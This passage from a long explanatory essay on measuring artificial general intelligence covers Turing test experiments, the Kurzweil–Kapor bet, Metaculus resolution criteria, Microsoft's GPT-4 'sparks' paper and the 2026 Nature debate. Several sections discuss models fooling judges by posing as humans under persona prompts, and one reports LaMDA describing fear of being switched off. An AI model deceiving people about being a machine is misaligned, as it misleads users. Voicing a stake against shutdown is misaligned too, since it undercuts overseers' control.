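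Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can appear more human than people do because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have caught up with GPT-4.5 if they, like the model, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

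### A test that the model failed

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result. They argued that none of the studies reporting a pass had followed Turing's instructions faithfully, and ran a three-player game that followed those instructions as closely as they could. They set no time limit. They also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman, to provide the benchmark Turing had described. Only one participant failed to identify the model, GPT-4-Turbo.

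The scoring is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A man pretending to be a woman against a real woman would normally fool fewer than half the interrogators, so Jones and Bergen's 50% threshold is probably stricter than Turing's. The choice of model is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen's judges also identified GPT-4o, which is from the same generation as GPT-4-Turbo, as the machine in 79% of games when it had only the basic prompt.

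The wording of the prompt could matter just as much, since the persona alone raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points. The effect of time is harder to assess. Extending Jones and Bergen's games from five minutes to fifteen made little difference, but a judge with no limit can keep asking questions until one witness slips. The two experiments differed in all these respects and in their participants, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Temtsin and colleagues showed that a language model could fail a careful version of the test in 2025, but their result is weak evidence about the stronger models that came later.

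People also disagree about what a pass would mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three views: that language models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, that they have passed but are not intelligent, and that they have not passed. Temtsin and colleagues take the third view of GPT-4-Turbo. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, comes close to the third view in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, where he objected that fooling many people is different from fooling a trained judge. Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the rest. This is weak evidence against Marcus, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have tried to expose one. Jones and Bergen recommend testing experts, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise.

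### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The terms of a 2002 bet set out a stricter version of the test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out the rules. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Every judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, or 24 hours in total. All four candidates may invent a life story. Neither the foils nor the judges may have machine help.

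The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
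| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the first two judges also declare the computer human, the computer meets the first condition but fails the second, because its median matches only foil C's. If Judge 1 had ranked the computer above foil B, giving the computer a 3 and foil B a 2, the computer's median would rise to 3 and foil B's would fall to 2, so the computer would pass.

One judge's opinion about two candidates can therefore decide the result. Chance also plays a large part, because even a computer that the judges could not tell from the foils at all would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time. Each session must include at least three such trials, which would reduce the role of chance, but the general rules do not say how many the computer has to pass. The committee would have to decide that beforehand.

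Kurzweil did not treat Eugene Goostman's result as a win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of the program's conversation, found it lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims. As of December 2026, there is no public report of a session under the rules of the bet. Barnett (2020) put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the forecasters' estimate stood at 85% in October 2025.

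### The long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a different standard. "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the humans competing with the AI all have an expert understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the human participants to show that they are human. Other Metaculus questions, about when AGI will arrive, use Turing tests of this kind in their resolution criteria.

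An AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, it passes if five judges each place it above at least one human, even if the other five all place it last.

The pass mark is generous, despite the demanding conditions. Judges who were guessing would put the AI last among the six candidates about 17% of the time. Under this rule, experts could put it last 50% of the time, three times the chance rate, and it would still pass. How generous the rule is depends on the number of human participants. With only one, half the judges would have to rank the AI above that person, which is Jones and Bergen's standard.

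As of December 2026, there is no public report of an AI passing or failing a full test under these conditions, so nobody knows how the models of 2026 would do. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games with judges from the general public differ substantially from two hours with experts. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the likely date of a pass at May 2029.

### Whether the test measures intelligence

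Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how human-like a system is, and intelligence only indirectly. Their results support this. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with either prompt, yet the persona prompt doubled its score, so most of the difference must come from its manner. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people.

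They also reply that manner cannot be the whole explanation. Each game compares the machine directly with a real person, so a machine that wins half its games must seem more human than half the people it meets. They argue that superficial tricks alone cannot win that many games, even though a superficial mistake can lose one. The scores give this some support, because GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa only 56% with the same persona. Still, given what the judges asked, the difference may be due mostly to social abilities.

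Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a Turing test on nine systems that converse aloud, collecting 2,968 judgements on conversations involving those systems and 28 people. None of the systems passed. A machine can fail a spoken test because of its voice, whatever its other abilities. Turing had tried to exclude irrelevant clues of this kind by having the answers typed.

The test also rewards deception. A machine that admits to being one fails, however intelligent it is, while the human witness can simply tell the truth. Pantsar (2025) makes this objection in *Intelligence is not deception*, and notes that the test appears in virtually every AI textbook although reports of programs passing it have had relatively little effect. In the test's defence, sustained deception does take some intelligence, since the deceiver has to anticipate what the other person will find convincing.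 But deception is only one ability among many, and developers who train their models to be honest about what they are have good reasons to suppress it. In Turing's original game, the man had to deceive too. Some readers think Turing wanted the machine and its human opponent both to pose as women, which would require both to deceive.

Turing himself raised the problem of capable systems that are not human-like. He noted that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. That is a fair answer for machines that pass but doesn't help with a machine that fails, so Copeland reads success in the game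 as arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The language models with the basic prompt are a real example of this problem. GPT-4o scored 21% and ELIZA 23%, though GPT-4o could write working programs and ELIZA could do little more than rearrange its user's sentences.

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised an objection to treating success in the test as sufficient for thinking. They imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation of a given length, which would pass by looking up answers without thinking. Such a table is finite but too large to build. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. With 30 different characters to choose from, there are 30^300, or about 10^443, possible messages of that length, and the table would have to cover all of them for the first message alone. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Copeland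 replies that the objection would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every conceivable world, but that Turing offered only a criterion for the actual world.

That rules out a complete table, but a machine does not need one if judges ask predictable questions. Eugene Goostman only had to get through five minutes with stock replies and excuses, and it still convinced only a third of the judges. Whether passing is enough to show intelligence therefore depends on how searching the questions are, which is a reason to prefer long tests with expert judges.

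The best argument for keeping the test is that it does not require anyone to define intelligence first. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) credits the test's survival to Turing's recognition that human intelligence was largely unknown and likely to remain so for some time. If a list of abilities leaves out something important, an interrogator can still ask about it, though so far few have done so.

### Proposals to replace it

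One response is to keep the judge but no longer require the machine to pass as human. Ng (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge compares a computer with a skilled professional, each with access to a web browser and video calls. Small talk and slang help the machine much less in this test, but it moves towards measuring economic usefulness and raises the standard from an ordinary person to a professional.

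Others want to stop comparing machines with people altogether. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports that the consensus at a 2025 conference in Cambridge was that the test was not dead but had become "a limiting metaphor". In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five co-authors developed a similar view in "The next Turing tests", an article in Science. They would judge AI from three standpoints, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of them belongs. "Diversity" is about whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, and they reject the idea of a single ladder that leads up to human level and beyond. "Partnership" is about whether working with the system empowers people or leaves them dependent and less skilled. "Systemicity" is about whether using it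 benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

These are sensible questions to ask before using a system, and the objection to a single scale fits models that write excellent programs but are recognisable as machines in conversation. However, the questions do not help to recognise AGI, because a pocket calculator could do well on all three.

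## Expert impressions, from GPT-4 to the 2026 argument in Nature

Judges in a Turing test have a few minutes and do not know which witness is the machine. Researchers usually assess a new AI system less formally. They know what it is, use it for days or months on whatever tasks occur to them, and decide how intelligent it seems. They can follow up surprising answers and try things that no benchmark covers, but they also choose the tasks, mark the answers and decide when to stop.

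### ELIZA and LaMDA

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a computer with understanding because its replies sound appropriate. It is named after ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used as a check on their judges. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

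People who work on AI can make a similar mistake. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was checking whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, produced discriminatory language. In June 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. He published an edited conversation in which LaMDA's replies described it as a person that was afraid of being switched off. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told The Washington Post. Google rejected the claim and fired him the next month.

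Lemoine had raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asking whether that was true. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and agreeing was a plausible continuation, so LaMDA's answer was almost no evidence of whether it was sentient. Sentience is different from general intelligence, but a leading question can mislead someone judging either one.

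### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of AGI

Language models soon astonished many other experts. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote in 2023 that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and begun to communicate. That March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper in which they called OpenAI's GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they had spent six months with an unrestricted version of the model, before OpenAI fine-tuned it for release. They did not know exactly what data OpenAI had trained it on.

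Bubeck explained how he and his colleagues chose their tasks on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). They distrusted published benchmarks because GPT-4 might have been trained on them. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to reveal whether a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams for people were unreliable for a different reason, because they took for granted abilities that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offered mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, but interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's events tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Bubeck therefore preferred to give it difficult, creative requests whose answers nobody could look up, and then discuss the result with it.

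In the best-known example, Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams. The model had to describe the animal in code as a set of shapes and positions. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs, and Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there was no TikZ unicorn online for GPT-4 to copy. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the team then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. This suggests that the model could connect lines of code with parts of an animal. However, a model that had memorised the whole program could also have restored the missing lines, so the second result still depends on Bubeck being right that there was no such program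 online.

In another task, the Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Its answer put the book at the bottom, the eggs on top of it in three spaced rows, and the laptop on the eggs, keyboard up, as a flat platform for the bottle. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the end of the answer, in which the nail stands on the bottle cap with its point in the air. The stated reason was that the sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling or sliding off. The arrangement is clever, but the reason is wrong because a tip pointing upwards touches nothing, and a reader impressed by the placement of the eggs could easily miss the mistake.

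Bubeck was open about GPT-4's limitations, including its inability to plan ahead. In one puzzle, he asked it which single digit to change in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to alter the total in a particular way. To reach 595, a person might try one digit after another until she noticed that changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7. GPT-4 simply named a digit. If that digit was wrong, the model then produced a justification for it, because its earlier words were now part of the text it was continuing.

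GPT-4 also made elementary mistakes in addition, though fewer when it wrote out every step. It invented facts, including a gate number for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. It retained nothing from one session to the next, and users could not easily teach it new concepts. Bubeck gave these last two gaps as his reasons for calling GPT-4 only "lowercase" AGI. He added that it could not prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and wondered what it would mean if a successor proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

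Critics objected mainly to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that the paper was an example of companies using the research format for publicity. He pointed out that Bubeck and colleagues had themselves called their approach subjective and informal in the introduction. They had also selected the examples they printed, and a striking example does not show how often the model fails at similar tasks.

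In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus argued that nobody outside the companies could test the central claim, because they had no access to the training data and could not check whether it contained the test questions. He also reported a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, a newly invented puzzle might be a valid test only the first time someone used it.

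Outsiders could not repeat the experiments either, because the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was different and, according to Microsoft, less powerful. Anyone who got a worse unicorn from it could not tell whether the original drawing was a lucky result or came from a better model.

Still, the paper was much better evidence than Lemoine's conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, altered some to see whether it could cope, and reported its failures. They had good grounds for saying that it was far more general than Deep Blue or ELIZA. But the unicorn and egg tasks show little about how GPT-4 compared with people, because nobody had given people the same tasks.

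### The argument in Nature

Nearly three years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The article appeared in Nature in February 2026 as an invited comment. Its authors were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They relied less on their own sessions with a model than on an argument about what should count as evidence:

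1. General intelligence comes in degrees. It takes breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. There is no exact threshold, but people clearly have it and a pocket calculator does not.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. No individual person can do everything.
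3. We infer general intelligence in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides the matter, but evidence accumulates. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models behave in ways that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence.
5. Therefore, insofar as individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

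The authors sorted the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy, for which they could cite GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement because few people reach it.

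In the first premise, "human-level" sounds like a point on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the assumption behind such talk, that intelligences can be ranked on a single line. A system far above people in some abilities and far below them in others has no obvious place on that line. Chen and colleagues can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that the models have enough breadth and depth, but their argument then depends heavily on what counts as enough.

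General intelligence cannot mean mastery of everything, so the second premise is right on that point. But most human gaps are in expertise, such as speaking Chinese or doing calculus. Nearly every adult can remember last week's instructions and learn the layout of a new office. GPT-4's lack of memory was a gap in this more basic kind of ability, and the limits of individual people's expertise don't justify calling a machine generally intelligent when it lacks an ability that almost everyone has.

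### The objections they answered

One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues could reply that the models had solved new mathematical problems, a point included in the summary of their case in Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. The examples were modest at the time. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argued that the models had merely searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems were unsolved because they were obscure. But known techniques can be enough to solve a new problem. Each such solution counts against the prediction that models must fail on new problems, though it does not settle whether they understand what they are doing.

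Critics also say that models lack a representation of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if the situation changed. By this definition, GPT-4 has a world model if it can predict what would happen to the eggs under a piano instead of a laptop. The definition has the advantage of making the objection testable, but it will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Searle that a program can give correct answers without understanding them.

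The 2026 *Nature* article answers the objection that models have no goals of their own by imagining the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, and argues that it would still be intelligent. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Will Conner thought this dismissed the objection far too quickly. On a plausible view, Conner argued, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, so an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

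They respond similarly to the claim that general intelligence requires a body, which they regard as anthropocentric. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story objected in the same discussion that the article's own definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", is also anthropocentric. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the authors cannot later dismiss them as human peculiarities. They could drop physical tasks from the definition, as many people have, but that would make the criterion narrower.

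Models also state falsehoods confidently. The authors say that this is becoming less common and that people have false memories and biases too. That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, and her errors would probably cluster there. He thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable. If he is right, a model's errors are harder to work around even when they are no more frequent than a person's.

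Finally, models need vastly more examples than children do. The authors compare two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach that level and the other only one, and say that they play equally well. They do, but the faster learner would have better prospects if both took up Go. Chollet defines AGI in terms of efficient learning, so under his definition the analogy undermines the authors' case.

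### Two black boxes, or one

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, disputes the third premise. Chen and colleagues compare people and language models as though both were black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it works, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they statistically predict the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain to establish AGI.

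Vannacci's requirement is too strong. Engineers train a model to predict the next word, but that does not explain how the trained model does it. Bergen says in Johnson's article that the builders do not understand why they succeeded. Natural selection explains why people have brains that help them survive, yet nobody concludes from this that people do not think. All behaviour presumably has some mechanism, so if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, people would fail the requirement too.

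The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument on Daily Nous from the same difference between people and machines. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. Engineers built language models using enormous amounts of human writing, so human-sounding answers from a model are weaker evidence of human-like ability than the same answers from a person. Chen and colleagues are right that behaviour is evidence in both cases, but that doesn't make it equally strong evidence.

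Maudlin uses the look-up table objection, familiar from the Turing test, to argue that no output alone could ever show intelligence. The table would be impossibly large, but that doesn't matter to him because his point is about the concept of intelligence. He also takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

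### From general intelligence to AGI

*Turing cycles*, a short reply published online, argues that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The first term might describe a system that can do many different things, while the second brings to mind superintelligence and film robots. Chen and colleagues do, however, explicitly distinguish AGI from superintelligence. The reply also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title is yes in one sense and no in another.

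Chen and colleagues wrote for readers who had met the term "AGI" in company announcements and films, and many would have taken the conclusion to be stronger than the premises support. If AGI means only a machine that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, the term's meaning does not shift during the argument, and readers are responsible for any other associations they bring to it.

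Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, and that people who claim AGI has been achieved have since weakened it. Robustness was prominent in earlier definitions, but the meaning was less stable than they suggest, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

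### What behaviour leaves open

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to treating behaviour as decisive. They cite a classic 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new pictures, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

A more recent experiment had language models and people judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

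*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, contains a similar example from law. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, wrote that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written decisions, which leave out many of the judges' actual reasons.

In both cases, researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, checking confidence as well as verdicts and comparing the models with judges as well as students. These examples count against relying on a narrow set of outputs, but not against using behaviour as evidence. A different process also doesn't necessarily mean less intelligence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that a system might reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. Chen and colleagues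 would accept that. The difference matters for their conclusion when it makes the system fail in situations the tests left out.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. But many functionalists also care about how a system's internal parts work together, so they can deny that a look-up table thinks even if its answers are perfect.

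Researchers can study those internal parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence. In the egg puzzle, behavioural evidence would be whether the stack stands up. Representational evidence would be a pattern inside the model that encodes which objects are fragile. To get mechanistic evidence, researchers would alter that pattern and see whether the model stopped protecting the eggs. Mechanistic evidence is the strongest of the three, because a model can encode information that it never uses. For models that act as agents, representational and mechanistic evidence was mostly absent in October 2026, so the argument still depends mostly on behaviour.

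### Turning impressions into evidence

Using a system freely is a good way to find out what to test, but the tester has to accept some constraints to turn those impressions into evidence.

The tester should draw the tasks at random. She might number 2,000 requests that people sent to their colleagues last month and have a computer pick 30. The results would apply only to similar tasks, since a sample of office requests shows little about learning a new game. Random selection also prevents the tester from choosing only the tasks where the system succeeded. A system that fails half the time will still succeed at about 30 of 60 tasks, and a paper could present those successes without the failures.

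Suppose the system succeeds at all 30 tasks drawn at random. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − p)^30. For a failure rate of 10%, this is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a perfect record would be unusual but quite possible. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

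A system that completes thirty tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 10%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure. The difference matters in long jobs, because a system that fails at one task in ten would complete ten in a row without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

People should do the same tasks as the machine, with the same time and tools, and raters should mark all the answers without knowing their source. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he had asked GPT-4 about an argument with his wife, and that its advice was so thoughtful that he learned from it. His impression may have been right, but testing it would have required a blind comparison with advice from several friends or counsellors. Raters can sometimes recognise a machine by its style, so the tester should also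 ask them to guess the source of each answer and check whether they do better than chance.

Several raters should score each answer separately before discussing it. If they disagree widely, the score depends heavily on who gave it. Agreement is more reassuring, but they may all overrate fluent prose. Mitchell points out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that many AI practitioners see intelligence very differently from people who study cognition, which is a reason to include both on the panel.

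A random sample can easily miss rare failures, so someone should also search for them, preferably someone keen to find them. Shane Legg has proposed an adversarial stage like this for a test of AGI. One commenter on Leiter Reports described how the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew it well, but an "ear" label might point to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, suspected a weakness in how developers attach image systems to language models, and expected it to disappear within one to three years. The example revealed a real failure, but not how fundamental it was. Because a determined search will find some failures in anybody, they should be listed separately from the results of the random sample.

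Testers should write down their predictions before the test begins. Bubeck said GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't. That would be stronger evidence if he had listed them first, since surprises are easier to remember than expected results. Marcus did publish lists, but of current failures rather than predictions. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that GPT-3 could solve most of the problems he had used against GPT-2, and GPT-4 could solve most of the 15 he had used against GPT-3. This is good evidence that those failures were not permanent limits of language models, but weaker evidence of general ability, because developers can train a model on any published list.

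## The Metaculus questions on when AGI arrives

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. On a question about a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. People usually quote its median, the date by which the forecasters together give the event a 50% chance of happening. The site also scores its users and tracks their records, which gives them a reason to revise old forecasts, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

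A forecast can be scored only if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. People may disagree about whether Oslo had a hard winter, but anyone can look up whether the mean January temperature at its main weather station was below −5°C. The temperature question is slightly different, though, since a mild January may follow a harsh December. Forecasting AGI likewise requires resolution criteria that stand in for the idea without matching it exactly, and AGI is a much vaguer idea than a hard winter.

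### The rules for "weakly general" AI

In January 2020 a Metaculus user called Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The system has to meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. Our World in Data (2023) reproduced much of the text. In full, the system must:

- pass, reliably, the type of Turing test that the Loebner Prize set for its silver medal;
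- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable dataset where people score 90% or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, seeing only images of the pages and having fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

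The system must also be "unified", which rules out four separate programs packaged together. In the wording that the software designer Matuschak quotes, it should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example.

### How much of the list AI has met

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, thought the Atari game was the only test left to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in 2020) with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test. All three claims are open to some doubt.

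A Winograd schema is a sentence in which a small change alters who a pronoun refers to. In "Anna lent Ruth an umbrella because she had two", "she" is Anna. If the last word is "none" instead, "she" is Ruth. GPT-3 probably did not meet the condition as written. OpenAI reported scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, the dataset the question names. Later models almost certainly gained the last few points, so this affects when the condition was met more than whether it was met.

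GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in OpenAI's tests, above the 600 threshold. Whether it meets the limit on SAT exams in the training data is unclear, because OpenAI has not published what GPT-4 trained on, and a large sample of the web could easily contain more than ten past papers. Taken literally, the limit may disqualify most leading models, however good they are at mathematics.

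The Turing test condition is the hardest to judge. The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal, which nobody ever won, for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation. The contest was last held in 2019, and Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The weak AGI question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so somebody has to decide which tests qualify. Judges in the old contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, and Metaculus's administrators used this as a guide to interpreting the condition. GPT-4.5 usually fooled the judges in Jones and Bergen's study, but they mostly made small talk with it.

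*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this would be the last condition to be met because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge can look for a machine's weak points. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, gave a 60% chance.

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game about an explorer in an Aztec temple, is hard for programs that learn games, which often begin with random moves and repeat whatever raises the score. In the first room, nothing scores until the explorer gets past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key. The 100-hour limit makes the game harder still because it allows only 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, far fewer than such programs usually need.

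DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on this game and 56 other Atari games in 2020, but it needed far more practice than a human and could not have taken an exam. Language models could take exams but played games poorly. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 0.5% of a set of classic video games when playing from the screen in real time, and 1.6% of an easier version in which the game paused while the model chose its next move.

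GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have improved a great deal at unfamiliar games since then. But Metaculus still listed the weak question as open in late October 2026, and there is no public report of a resolution since.

Mollick's tally also uses three different models, but the rules require one. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the Atari game and the "unified system" rule as reasons to bet against. The rule is easier to meet than it looks because new models mostly keep their predecessors' skills, but a single system still has to show all four skills.

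### The rules for "general" AI

Barnett posted *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020, with much harder conditions. A copy on the betting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives them in full. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to favour the humans and expose the machine;
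- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, on its own from instructions written for people, once somebody has connected it to suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues known as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another set by Hendrycks and colleagues, counting only its first answer to each.

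The system has to pass the Turing test only once, if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed, and it has to build the model Ferrari only once. It must again be unified, so it should be able to report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car.

The weak question's conditions are meant to be easy for a typical graduate, but the general question's only have to be within reach of "at least some humans". The MMLU condition barely meets even that standard, because hardly anyone could average 90% across law, medicine, physics and more than fifty other subjects. It also sets a minimum score for each subject, so a model that averaged 97% would fail if it scored 74% in one. Many errors in that subject's answer key could be enough to cause such a score.

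The general question can resolve in three ways, and the first to happen counts. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, the developers of an existing system can make a "confident credible statement" that it is able to, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choosing can decide by majority vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be well before the question resolves. Accepting the developers' statement is a sensible shortcut because nobody then has to run the tests, but it relies on a company's account of its own product.

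### How the dates moved

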